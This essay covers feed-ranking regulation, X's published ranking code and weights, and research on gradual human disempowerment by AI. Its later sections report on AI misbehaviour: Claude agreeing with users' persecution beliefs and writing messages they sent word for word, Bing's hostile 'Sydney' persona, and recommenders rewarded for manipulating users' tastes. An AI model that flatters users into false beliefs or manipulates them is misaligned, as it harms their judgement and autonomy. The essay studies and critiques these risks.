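In the Commission's case over reporting and appeals, Meta promised to let people report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Users whose posts Meta removes will be able to submit a written argument and attachments.

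A company can change its ranking many times while a regulator investigates one version of it. Facebook changed its news ranking within days of the 2020 election, and Twitter's engineers reportedly multiplied the scores of Musk's posts in less than a day. The threat of a fine, which under the DSA could exceed €12 billion for Meta, may still lead a company to alter a feed before a regulator reaches a decision. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because platforms seldom explain why they changed a ranking weight.

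### China's control of the rule

China regulates ranking more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, several months before the EU adopted the DSA. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them jointly with three other government bodies.

Some of the rules resemble European ones. Companies must disclose that they use recommendation algorithms and explain the basic principles. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels a company uses to describe their interests. The rules also forbid algorithms that encourage addiction, and they require delivery companies to protect workers' rights when software assigns orders and calculates pay.

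Other provisions require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", official phrases for content that the Communist Party approves of. Companies must display such content in places that attract attention, such as home screens and trending lists. They must also set up ways for staff to intervene manually. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launch and submit an assessment of its own safety. In August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 registered algorithms, including ones from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

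The fines under these rules are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The government's main leverage is its power to suspend or close a service. In April 2018 it ordered ByteDance to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and videos. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for a product that conflicted with "socialist core values". He promised to build correct values into the company's technology and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

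ByteDance promised new ranking priorities in China after a single government order, but kept TikTok's algorithm despite years of American pressure. Chinese officials can decide what the software should promote and punish the company if it promotes something else, though they don't choose each video. A government could use this power to protect children from a harmful feed, but China's can also use it for propaganda, and Chinese users have no independent court in which to challenge the priorities it sets.

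## 2023 to 2026: language models take over ranking, moderation and answers

China's rules assume that engineers can specify what their software promotes. X offers the best public evidence on how far that is still true, because it published ranking code in March 2023 and again in January, May and August 2026. The releases also help to test whether machines "increasingly" decide what people see, as is often claimed.

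### Twitter's code in 2023

In 2023 Twitter's final ranking model used about 6,000 features, according to kuber.studio's *X Algorithm System Diagram*. A feature is a number that describes a reader, an author or a post, such as how often this reader has replied to this author. The newsletter helloai writes that engineers had designed hundreds of them by hand. A simple model first cut about 1,500 candidate posts to 500, and a larger neural network then used all the features to predict the reader's reactions. The company used a similar pair of models to choose which posts to send people as notifications.

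Engineers added heuristics, or rules of thumb, that were applied after the predictions. One stopped a single author from filling the feed, and another held back posts similar to those the reader had disliked. Different teams had built the system in layers over a decade, and helloai compares it to a city.

Twitter also published the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a revised set, with 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click on the author's profile that led to further activity, and 13.5 for a reply. A reply that the author then engaged with added 75, according to Social Media Today. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* found that likes had the lowest positive weight.

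Critics thought the release was mainly for show. One, quoted by Fortune (2023), called it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is a site where programmers share code). An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute objected more generally that data matters much more than code. Two different algorithms trained on the same records of behaviour will usually act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records.

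### One model replaces the features

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new code within a week and update it every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The code appeared on 20 January. By 15 May, sixteen weeks later, the company's notes listed one update. X (2026) said in both versions, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system."

The replacement is a model called Phoenix. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which learns from long sequences which items help to predict the next one. Its design comes from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's AI company xAI. The feed works in six steps:

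1. A store of recent posts called Thunder supplies posts from accounts the reader follows.
2. Phoenix searches the rest of X. It represents the reader and each post as lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the reader's.
3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with words the reader has muted.
4. Phoenix takes the reader's history of likes, replies and other reactions, and predicts how likely the reader is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, including blocking the author or reporting the post.
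5. The software combines the predictions into a weighted sum, then lowers the scores of repeated authors and adjusts those of accounts the reader does not follow.
6. It sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and removes any that another filter has marked as spam or violence.

Phoenix is based on Grok's design but learns mainly from records of how people reacted to posts, so it would be misleading to say that the Grok chatbot now reads every post and decides who should see it. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, finds it unclear what role Grok plays in the feed and doubts that publishing part of the code will resolve the question.

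Still, X did delegate more. In 2023 people chose the evidence, such as a count of past replies, and the model worked out how much each piece mattered. Phoenix does both, because it finds useful patterns in the sequence of reactions without anyone naming them first. But the difference is smaller than X's announcement suggests, because the 2023 neural network, with 6,000 inputs, was already too complicated for anyone to follow how it evaluated a single post.

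The change also makes it harder to remove an unwanted bias from the feed. If staff had found that the old system favoured people who post late at night, they could have started by deleting any feature that recorded the hour, though other features might have carried the same information. Phoenix may have learned the pattern without any such feature, in which case staff would have to change its training data, add a penalty or filter the results.

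X's engineers made Phoenix score each post independently of the other candidates, so the same reader and post get the same score whatever else is available. This restriction helps people check the model. X adopted it partly so that it could store and reuse scores.

### The numbers people still choose

X removed every hand-built feature used to make its predictions, but people still chose the weights applied to those predictions afterwards. X did not publish the weights at first. VentureBeat (2026) reported that X withheld them from the January release, and according to helloai, the file that should have contained them was missing in May. Outsiders had the scoring formula but not the numbers that make it favour one post over another.

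The company published the numbers on 13 August.

| What people set | January and May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on predicted reactions | Unpublished | Published, including 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report |
| Penalty for repeated authors | Described without a figure | Each further post by an author counts for less, down to a minimum of 25% |
| Adjustment for accounts the reader does not follow | Described without a figure | Score multiplied by 0.75 |
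| Filters | Names and purposes published | Much of the code published, but some rules and thresholds withheld |

Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that copying a post's link has a weight of 20, the largest positive weight among common reactions. Replies, quotes and private shares each have a weight of 5, and following the author has a weight of 4. The negative weights are larger in magnitude, at −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested" and −58.8 for muting.

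X's code multiplies each weight by the chance that a particular reader will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not by the number of people who have taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. People quickly divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction to the code the next day.

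For example, suppose a reader has a predicted 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.0234, so together they contribute about +0.027 to the post's score. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.03%, the report subtracts 0.0702 and the total falls to about −0.020. A tiny difference in predictions can therefore put the same post near the top of one reader's feed and far down another's.

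X says that reports mainly affect recommendations to people who behave like those who reported the post, and that its ranking counts only reports from people who found the post in their home feed. This limits what an organised group can do by reporting a post it dislikes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose figures match Antipov's, cautions that mass reports could still affect the separate moderation and safety systems.

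Three of the weights can be compared with those of 2023, along with the earlier figure for a report that helloai gives.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in 2026. Replies may still matter as much in the finished feed, because a new model may predict them more often than the old one did. But two of the four numbers did not change over those three years, even though X replaced most of the system around them.

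### Rules added after the score

The August code contains several more rules that people wrote. One spreads attention among authors. If k posts by the same author already rank higher in a reader's feed, the software multiplies the next one's score by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. Someone at X decided that an author's tenth post should keep at least a quarter of its score. Data about users could not have settled that alone, because it depends on how much variety X wants.

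Another rule can lift one recent post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place in a reader's feed, if fewer than 1,000 people have seen the post. A third rule reduces the scores of all posts to 75% of their value, except original posts from accounts the reader follows. Replies and reposts by followed accounts are therefore reduced as much as posts by strangers.

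In July X also began to favour posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, remarked that such a change should not have been necessary. The August code appears to include this change, raising the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual. If a reader has a 4% chance of replying to the post, the reply term rises from 0.20 to 0.80. If the chance is 0.2%, it rises only from 0.01 to 0.04. The rule therefore favours mutuals whose posts start conversations and does little for those whose posts the reader enjoys without replying. A person chose to favour mutuals, but the model's predictions determine which mutuals benefit most.

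In the same month, X fixed a fault that may have been filling feeds with posts from accounts people did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). Staff could correct the system once they understood what was wrong. Until then, users saw the results and could not tell whether they came from a fault or a deliberate choice.

The August release also casts doubt on whether X had fully replaced the old system. The January and May repositories contained only Rust and Python code. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that by August about 24% of the code was in Scala, and helloai had described Scala services as typical of the old design. Some of this code may belong to the filters. But Antipov lists SimClusters, the part of the 2023 system that groups accounts into communities, among the sources that still find posts for the feed. X's claim to have removed all hand-built features may be accurate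 for Phoenix, but the feed as a whole contained more of the old system than the earlier releases had shown.

### Checking the published code

X still has not published everything that determines what people see. The missing parts include the numbers Phoenix has learned from users' behaviour, the advertising auction and some of the thresholds for triggering a filter. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's objection about data applies more strongly to this system than to Twitter's in 2023, because the model now relies more on what it learns from data and less on features that a reader could find in the code.

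Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised on 15 July to open the company's entire codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that it matches the running system. These checks would need to be frequent, because engineers reportedly took less than a day to add Musk's personal multiplier in 2023 and could make a similar change within a day of any check.

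Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said users could give the code and their account data to any language model and ask what affects the visibility of their posts, according to Social Media Today. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also draws on a reading of the code done with the help of AI. In 2016, Danaher doubted this kind of partnership with software. It lets someone who cannot program ask about the rule and check the answer against a particular line of code, though it does not make X's system any simpler. Someone who cannot read that line has to trust the language model.

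### Software that judges posts

X uses a system separate from ranking to decide whether a reader may see a post at all. The system can allow the post, put it behind a warning or drop it, based on labels for spam, malicious links, sexual or violent images, abuse, incitement, impersonation and other categories.

X filters posts more strictly when the reader doesn't follow the author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system skips 26 checks if the reader does. Some of these checks use "high-recall" classifiers, which catch as much bad material as possible but wrongly flag more innocent posts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are spam. A cautious classifier might catch 30 of them and wrongly flag two innocent posts, while a high-recall one might catch 48 and wrongly flag 40. X accepts these extra mistakes only when it recommends posts to people who don't follow the author.

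An author may not notice a false label on her post because, as Antipov points out, her followers still see the post and respond to it while new readers stop arriving. In August, X began testing a tool that lets users download a summary of the labels on their accounts and posts from the past month. At first it was open only to a random group of eligible accounts at least a year old. European users already have a right to reasons for individual moderation decisions, but this summary could reveal a pattern across many posts.

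People wrote some of these rules for particular situations. One filter keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, and the programmers quoted the relevant law above it in the code. A label marked for emergency use only puts a post behind a warning and removes it from the home feed. Both let people change many automated decisions at once.

The May release added a service called Grox, which sorts posts into categories, detects spam and helps enforce X's policies. X has not published the prompts (written instructions) that Grox uses. These instructions matter for Justice Barrett's question because detailed ones would leave the model much less choice than a category name alone would.

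The code also cannot show how much of X's moderation is automated, because it contains the checks but no record of how often a person steps in. Even a published percentage would depend on what counts as automated. Software may find a post for a person to judge, judge a post without a person, or apply a person's earlier decision to an identical copy. A company that counts all three as automated will report a much higher figure than one that counts only the second, even if staff at both do the same work.

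### Predicting how long people read

In October Musk announced two more changes to the feed. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes them as a shift away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. One model would predict more accurately how long a person will look at a post, and another would find posts that people are likely to read to the end. X did not disclose how much weight either would have. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that it was unclear from the announcement whether all users already had the changes.

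In X's published August weights, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, so 30 seconds would add 0.12 to a post's score, as much as a 24% chance of a like. These figures are rough because X may scale its predictions before applying the weights. Still, a better model can reorder a feed even if nobody changes the weights. If the old model predicted 10 seconds of viewing for a long post and the new one predicts 60, the post's score would rise by 0.20.

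Spending longer on a post is also an ambiguous sign of what a reader wants. People may spend a minute on a post because it explains something well or because it makes them furious, and IBTimes UK points out that reading time does not measure accuracy. Milli and colleagues had already found that Twitter's ranking showed people political posts they would rather not have seen. Musk said that the time people spend on X was hitting new highs almost daily, a claim nobody outside the company has verified. He decided that the feed should predict attention better, and Phoenix and its successors will estimate which posts hold it.

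## 2023 to 2026: the argument that many small delegations add up to lost control

X's engineers can still change Phoenix's weights or switch it off. Since 2023, some AI researchers have argued that handovers like this one, each small and reversible at the time, could add up to an irreversible loss of control. They are mostly concerned with whole societies, and some think the loss could lead to human extinction. Feeds are a small part of their argument, but one of the few parts that researchers can already test.

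### Small delegations and collective choice

Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 of "collective disempowerment", in which a community loses the ability to decide together how to govern itself. They thought increasingly agentic systems might take power from all humans or concentrate it in what Burrell and Fourcade call the "coding elite", a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors.

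A community might deliberately hand over a whole function, such as setting taxes, to an AI system. Separate groups might also delegate one task after another because each group gains from doing so and the danger seems too small for any one of them to worry about.

Suppose each of 100 companies can gain 5 units of profit by letting software make its main decisions. Each time one does so, each of the 100 loses 0.1 units because the economy becomes harder for anyone to understand or correct. A company that delegates alone gains 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If all 100 delegate, each ends up with 5 − (100 × 0.1) = −5, so they are all worse off even though each did what was best for itself.

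Chan and colleagues argue that ceding decisions is not inevitable and "would be a result of collective human decisions". In the example, a rule binding all 100 companies would prevent the loss. But no company could prevent it alone, so much depends on whether people have a way to decide together.

Chan and colleagues also point to a change in recommender systems. Meta, YouTube and Spotify have used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring the most reward over time. If the reward depends on how much a person uses an app over several months, the system may earn more of it by changing her tastes, perhaps by interesting her in a subject that brings people back every day. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that such a system has an incentive to manipulate users, but say that measuring this on real platforms is still an open problem.

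### How a society could stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this worry into a theory of catastrophic risk. Most such theories describe a sudden takeover by AI. Theirs describes a slow one, in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
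3. If AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

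The argument depends mostly on the claim that societies serve people partly because they need them. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, so most people can buy things because they have work to sell. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that the soldiers may refuse. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and replaced the soldiers, these reasons to serve people would disappear even if every citizen kept the vote.

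Kulveit and colleagues admit that the effect of a state's dependence on its citizens is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. Their closest evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Strong institutions may survive when a state needs its citizens less, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its people's work, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario states would not.

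The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI puts most people out of work and the government shares out the profits. People can then buy food, but they depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture gains more control over what they read.

The loss of control might be hard to notice. In the milder version of the scenario, people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

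### What the theory says about culture and feeds

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas, practices and works of art, which survive if people adopt them and pass them on. Harmful ideas can spread this way too, but an ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them. AI could remove that limit if it produced the works, chose who saw them and made up much of the audience.

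Kulveit and colleagues discuss recommendation systems only briefly. They write that these algorithms have already helped make content more addictive, and that society has slowly become more aware of their dangers. They also compare artists who might one day work for AI audiences to creators who now cater to the quirks of social media algorithms.

This caution is sensible, because an engagement feed has replaced human editors but still depends on human readers. The feed ranks a post low if its model predicts that nobody will read, like or answer it. People therefore still influence what the feed shows, though more through their clicks than their considered wishes. That influence would be much weaker if software also wrote most posts and automated accounts supplied most of the reactions.

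Kulveit and colleagues' best example of culture that spreads through machines is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in later models' training data. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent this, so the example also shows people correcting the problem.

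### Losing power without a machine that wants it

In this account, humans can lose control without "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, states to keep up with other states, and individuals because it is patient and always available. Companies that expect to profit also lobby against rules that would slow them down.

Samuel's objection that machines have no will therefore doesn't refute the theory. But under the theory, humans could also lose power without machines gaining any. If no company can do without the software it depends on, no company can change the arrangement, and the software may be unable to change it either. Kulveit and colleagues go further, writing of power being "effectively handed over to AI systems". To support that, they would need to show AI systems keeping or changing the arrangement themselves, for instance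 by owning property or blocking their own replacement.

### Culture as the way in

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a later workshop paper, gives culture a larger role, calling it the "entry point" of the whole process. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops counting. But culture shapes what people want, so if AI changes their culture, they may want the result and feel no loss. Sahoo distinguishes AI that makes cultural works, AI that selects which ones people see, and AI that takes part in conversations as a companion, therapist or tutor.

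Feeds are the main evidence that this is already happening. Sahoo writes that recommendation algorithms have proved able to radicalise political debate, shift election results and erode trust in institutions across whole societies. Sahoo's only sources for this are a chapter by Gillespie and a book by Webster, both from 2014. They predate Twitter's ranking of its main feed and the trials that compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, so they cannot show how ranking affected later elections.

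The experiments support a much weaker claim than Sahoo's. Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of X's ranked feed changed some of people's opinions on policy but not their party loyalties, and none of the trials measured how people voted. Feeds may still have shifted an election, because trials on individuals cannot capture effects on a whole society, but nobody has shown what Sahoo states as fact.

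The idea that cultural loss keeps people from noticing it is also hard to test. If unhappy users are evidence of harm and contented users are evidence that AI has captured their tastes, no finding could count against the theory. People do sometimes notice such losses. In a study by Milli and colleagues, Twitter users tended to prefer the political posts in the chronological selection to those in their ranked feeds.

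*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) relies on better evidence, from experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025). People who repeatedly worked with an AI system became more biased in their judgements as small errors grew, and they did not realise how much the AI had contributed. This is still far from showing that a whole culture can change in the same way. According to the paper, a few corporations and states have the power to steer culture because they hold the capital, computing power and data behind the leading models. This points more to power being concentrated among a few people than to everyone losing it.

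### A right to override and the ability to use it

A simple reply to all these arguments is that people can take back what they delegate. This is usually true legally, since a company may change or remove its own software and a legislature may order it to.

The practical ability to override software is harder to keep. People have to notice a problem in time, which Wiener worried they might not do with fast machines. They also need a replacement for the software and must be able to bear the losses from switching.

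Companies that run feeds mostly still have this ability. Facebook eventually stopped rewarding anger, and a Dutch court made Meta redesign its apps within about three months. Restoring the earlier situation is harder. People who turned off X's algorithm still followed the accounts they had found through it.

People can also lose the ability to question an AI's recommendations. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that keep moving their analysts from long-term problems to the latest crisis. The analysts leave, and nobody who remains can question the AI's recommendations. People keep their votes and formal authority but no longer make the real decisions. In the paper's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting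 decisions. These figures depend on the model's assumptions rather than records of real institutions, and they are not a forecast.

Competition can deter people from overriding an algorithm even when they know exactly what to do. In Meta's 2020 trial, users with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. If only one company gave up ranking, it would probably lose some of that time to its rivals. If all the companies gave it up together, each would lose less. Meta's settlement with the American states reflects this, because the daily limit for teenagers becomes stricter if competitors accept similar terms.

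Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value is lost by obeying a rule, the more companies gain by evading it. For example, if a law required a person to approve every decision, a company might hire someone to approve 1,000 an hour. Countries face the same pressure if holding back would leave them poorer or weaker than their neighbours.

None of this makes delegation permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares the choices companies and governments now make about AI with the choice of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Once many lines share a gauge, changing it is costly even if another would work better. But Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" with an act in 1846, and the United States replaced more than 20 incompatible gauges with a common standard. People can change an arrangement that is very expensive to leave if they agree on what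 to do and how to pay for it.

### Resistance

Jedlička mainly objects that theories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that slows it. People respond to what they think a technology is doing to them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

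This criticism is fair, and the recent record of courts and regulators supports it. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become harder as governments use AI to predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and who would fight any attempt to remove it. If they succeeded, the software would stay because some people had the power to keep it.

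### Whether the owners lose too

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But it argues that the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would keep control unless AI systems became misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their operators did not intend. On this view, the risk is that a small group gains power over everyone else.

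Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning capital is not enough to keep humans in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class controlled most of the wealth and politics in almost every society, but it lost that position when the economy changed. Humans living on the income from a productive AI economy would be a similar aristocracy. Owners who do not understand their businesses might also lose control to whoever runs them.

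The comparison is good evidence that passive owners can lose power, but the aristocrats lost it to other people, such as factory owners, not to machines. AI systems could take the factory owners' place only if they controlled wealth themselves or if their owners became unable to judge or refuse their advice. Kulveit and colleagues think both are possible, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee.

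The remedy depends on whether an executive or nobody is in charge, though the difference may matter little to someone who has lost her job and her political influence. An executive can be sued, taxed or voted off a board, while a system that no one controls needs a rule that changes everyone's incentives at once.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, whose work on feeds separates what engineers control from what they cannot predict, doubts that AI is so exceptional. In April 2025 he and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to electricity. They explain that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They reject the tendency of both utopian and dystopian forecasts to treat AI like a separate species.

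*AI as Normal Technology* argues, in part, that a new capability does not change society by itself. In slides on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a product that uses it, such as a code editor, is an innovation. Diffusion happens as people start using the product and adapt what they do to it. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, because a model's test results do not show whether a product is useful. These steps could give institutions time to notice problems and respond.

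*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues could reply similarly, since their theory describes slow change and doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. More time helps only if people use it to preserve their ability to override AI systems.

New technology also reaches people unusually fast through feeds. A hospital that buys an AI system has to train its staff and reorganise its work. X can replace a ranking model without its users having to learn or agree to anything. Slow adoption therefore protects people less from changes to a feed than from changes to a hospital or a court.

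### Trying to measure the loss

Measurements could help settle these disagreements. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much widely viewed content humans create. They would also track the complexity of laws, because people cannot easily control rules they do not understand.

Sahoo's paper on memetic capture turns some of this into an index. One part measures human control over what people see:

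selection score = Σ (channel's reach × share of its decisions with meaningful human oversight) ÷ Σ (channel's reach)

Suppose a news site reaches one million people and humans oversee 90% of its choices, while a video app reaches nine million and humans oversee 2%. The score is (1 × 0.90 + 9 × 0.02) ÷ 10 = 0.108, or about 11%.

Sahoo counts oversight as meaningful only if a person has the authority to override the software and records show that people do so often enough. This test usefully distinguishes authority that people use from authority that exists only on paper. But a low override rate can mean either that reviewers approve everything without thinking or that the software makes few mistakes. A company could also raise its rate by reversing trivial decisions.

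The index has a larger gap for feeds because it counts individual decisions and doesn't measure who controls the ranking rule. When Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, a few people changed what millions saw, but nobody reviewed the individual posts, so the index score might not have changed.

### Handing judgement to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

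They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. Taking advice or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, does not count by itself. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

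| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had in fact become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

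Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with people, and users often sought that agreement. This looks closer to a feed that gives people more of what they respond to than to a machine imposing its aims.

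Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could unintentionally reward the behaviour that leads to these conversations, much as Facebook rewarded quarrels by counting comments. In separate feedback data, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

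The rates could be too low or too high. The study probably misses some harm, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The AI's ratings came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose check on something this rare. The 0.076% rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

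The study also covers one week and one company's product, and the researchers saw each conversation separately. Sharma and colleagues connect their results to the larger theory by suggesting that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the joint work no longer reflects human values. Their data do not test this and cannot show whether handing over judgement becomes hard to reverse. Someone who lets Claude write to her partner today can write the next message herself, but researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years to find out whether she still would.
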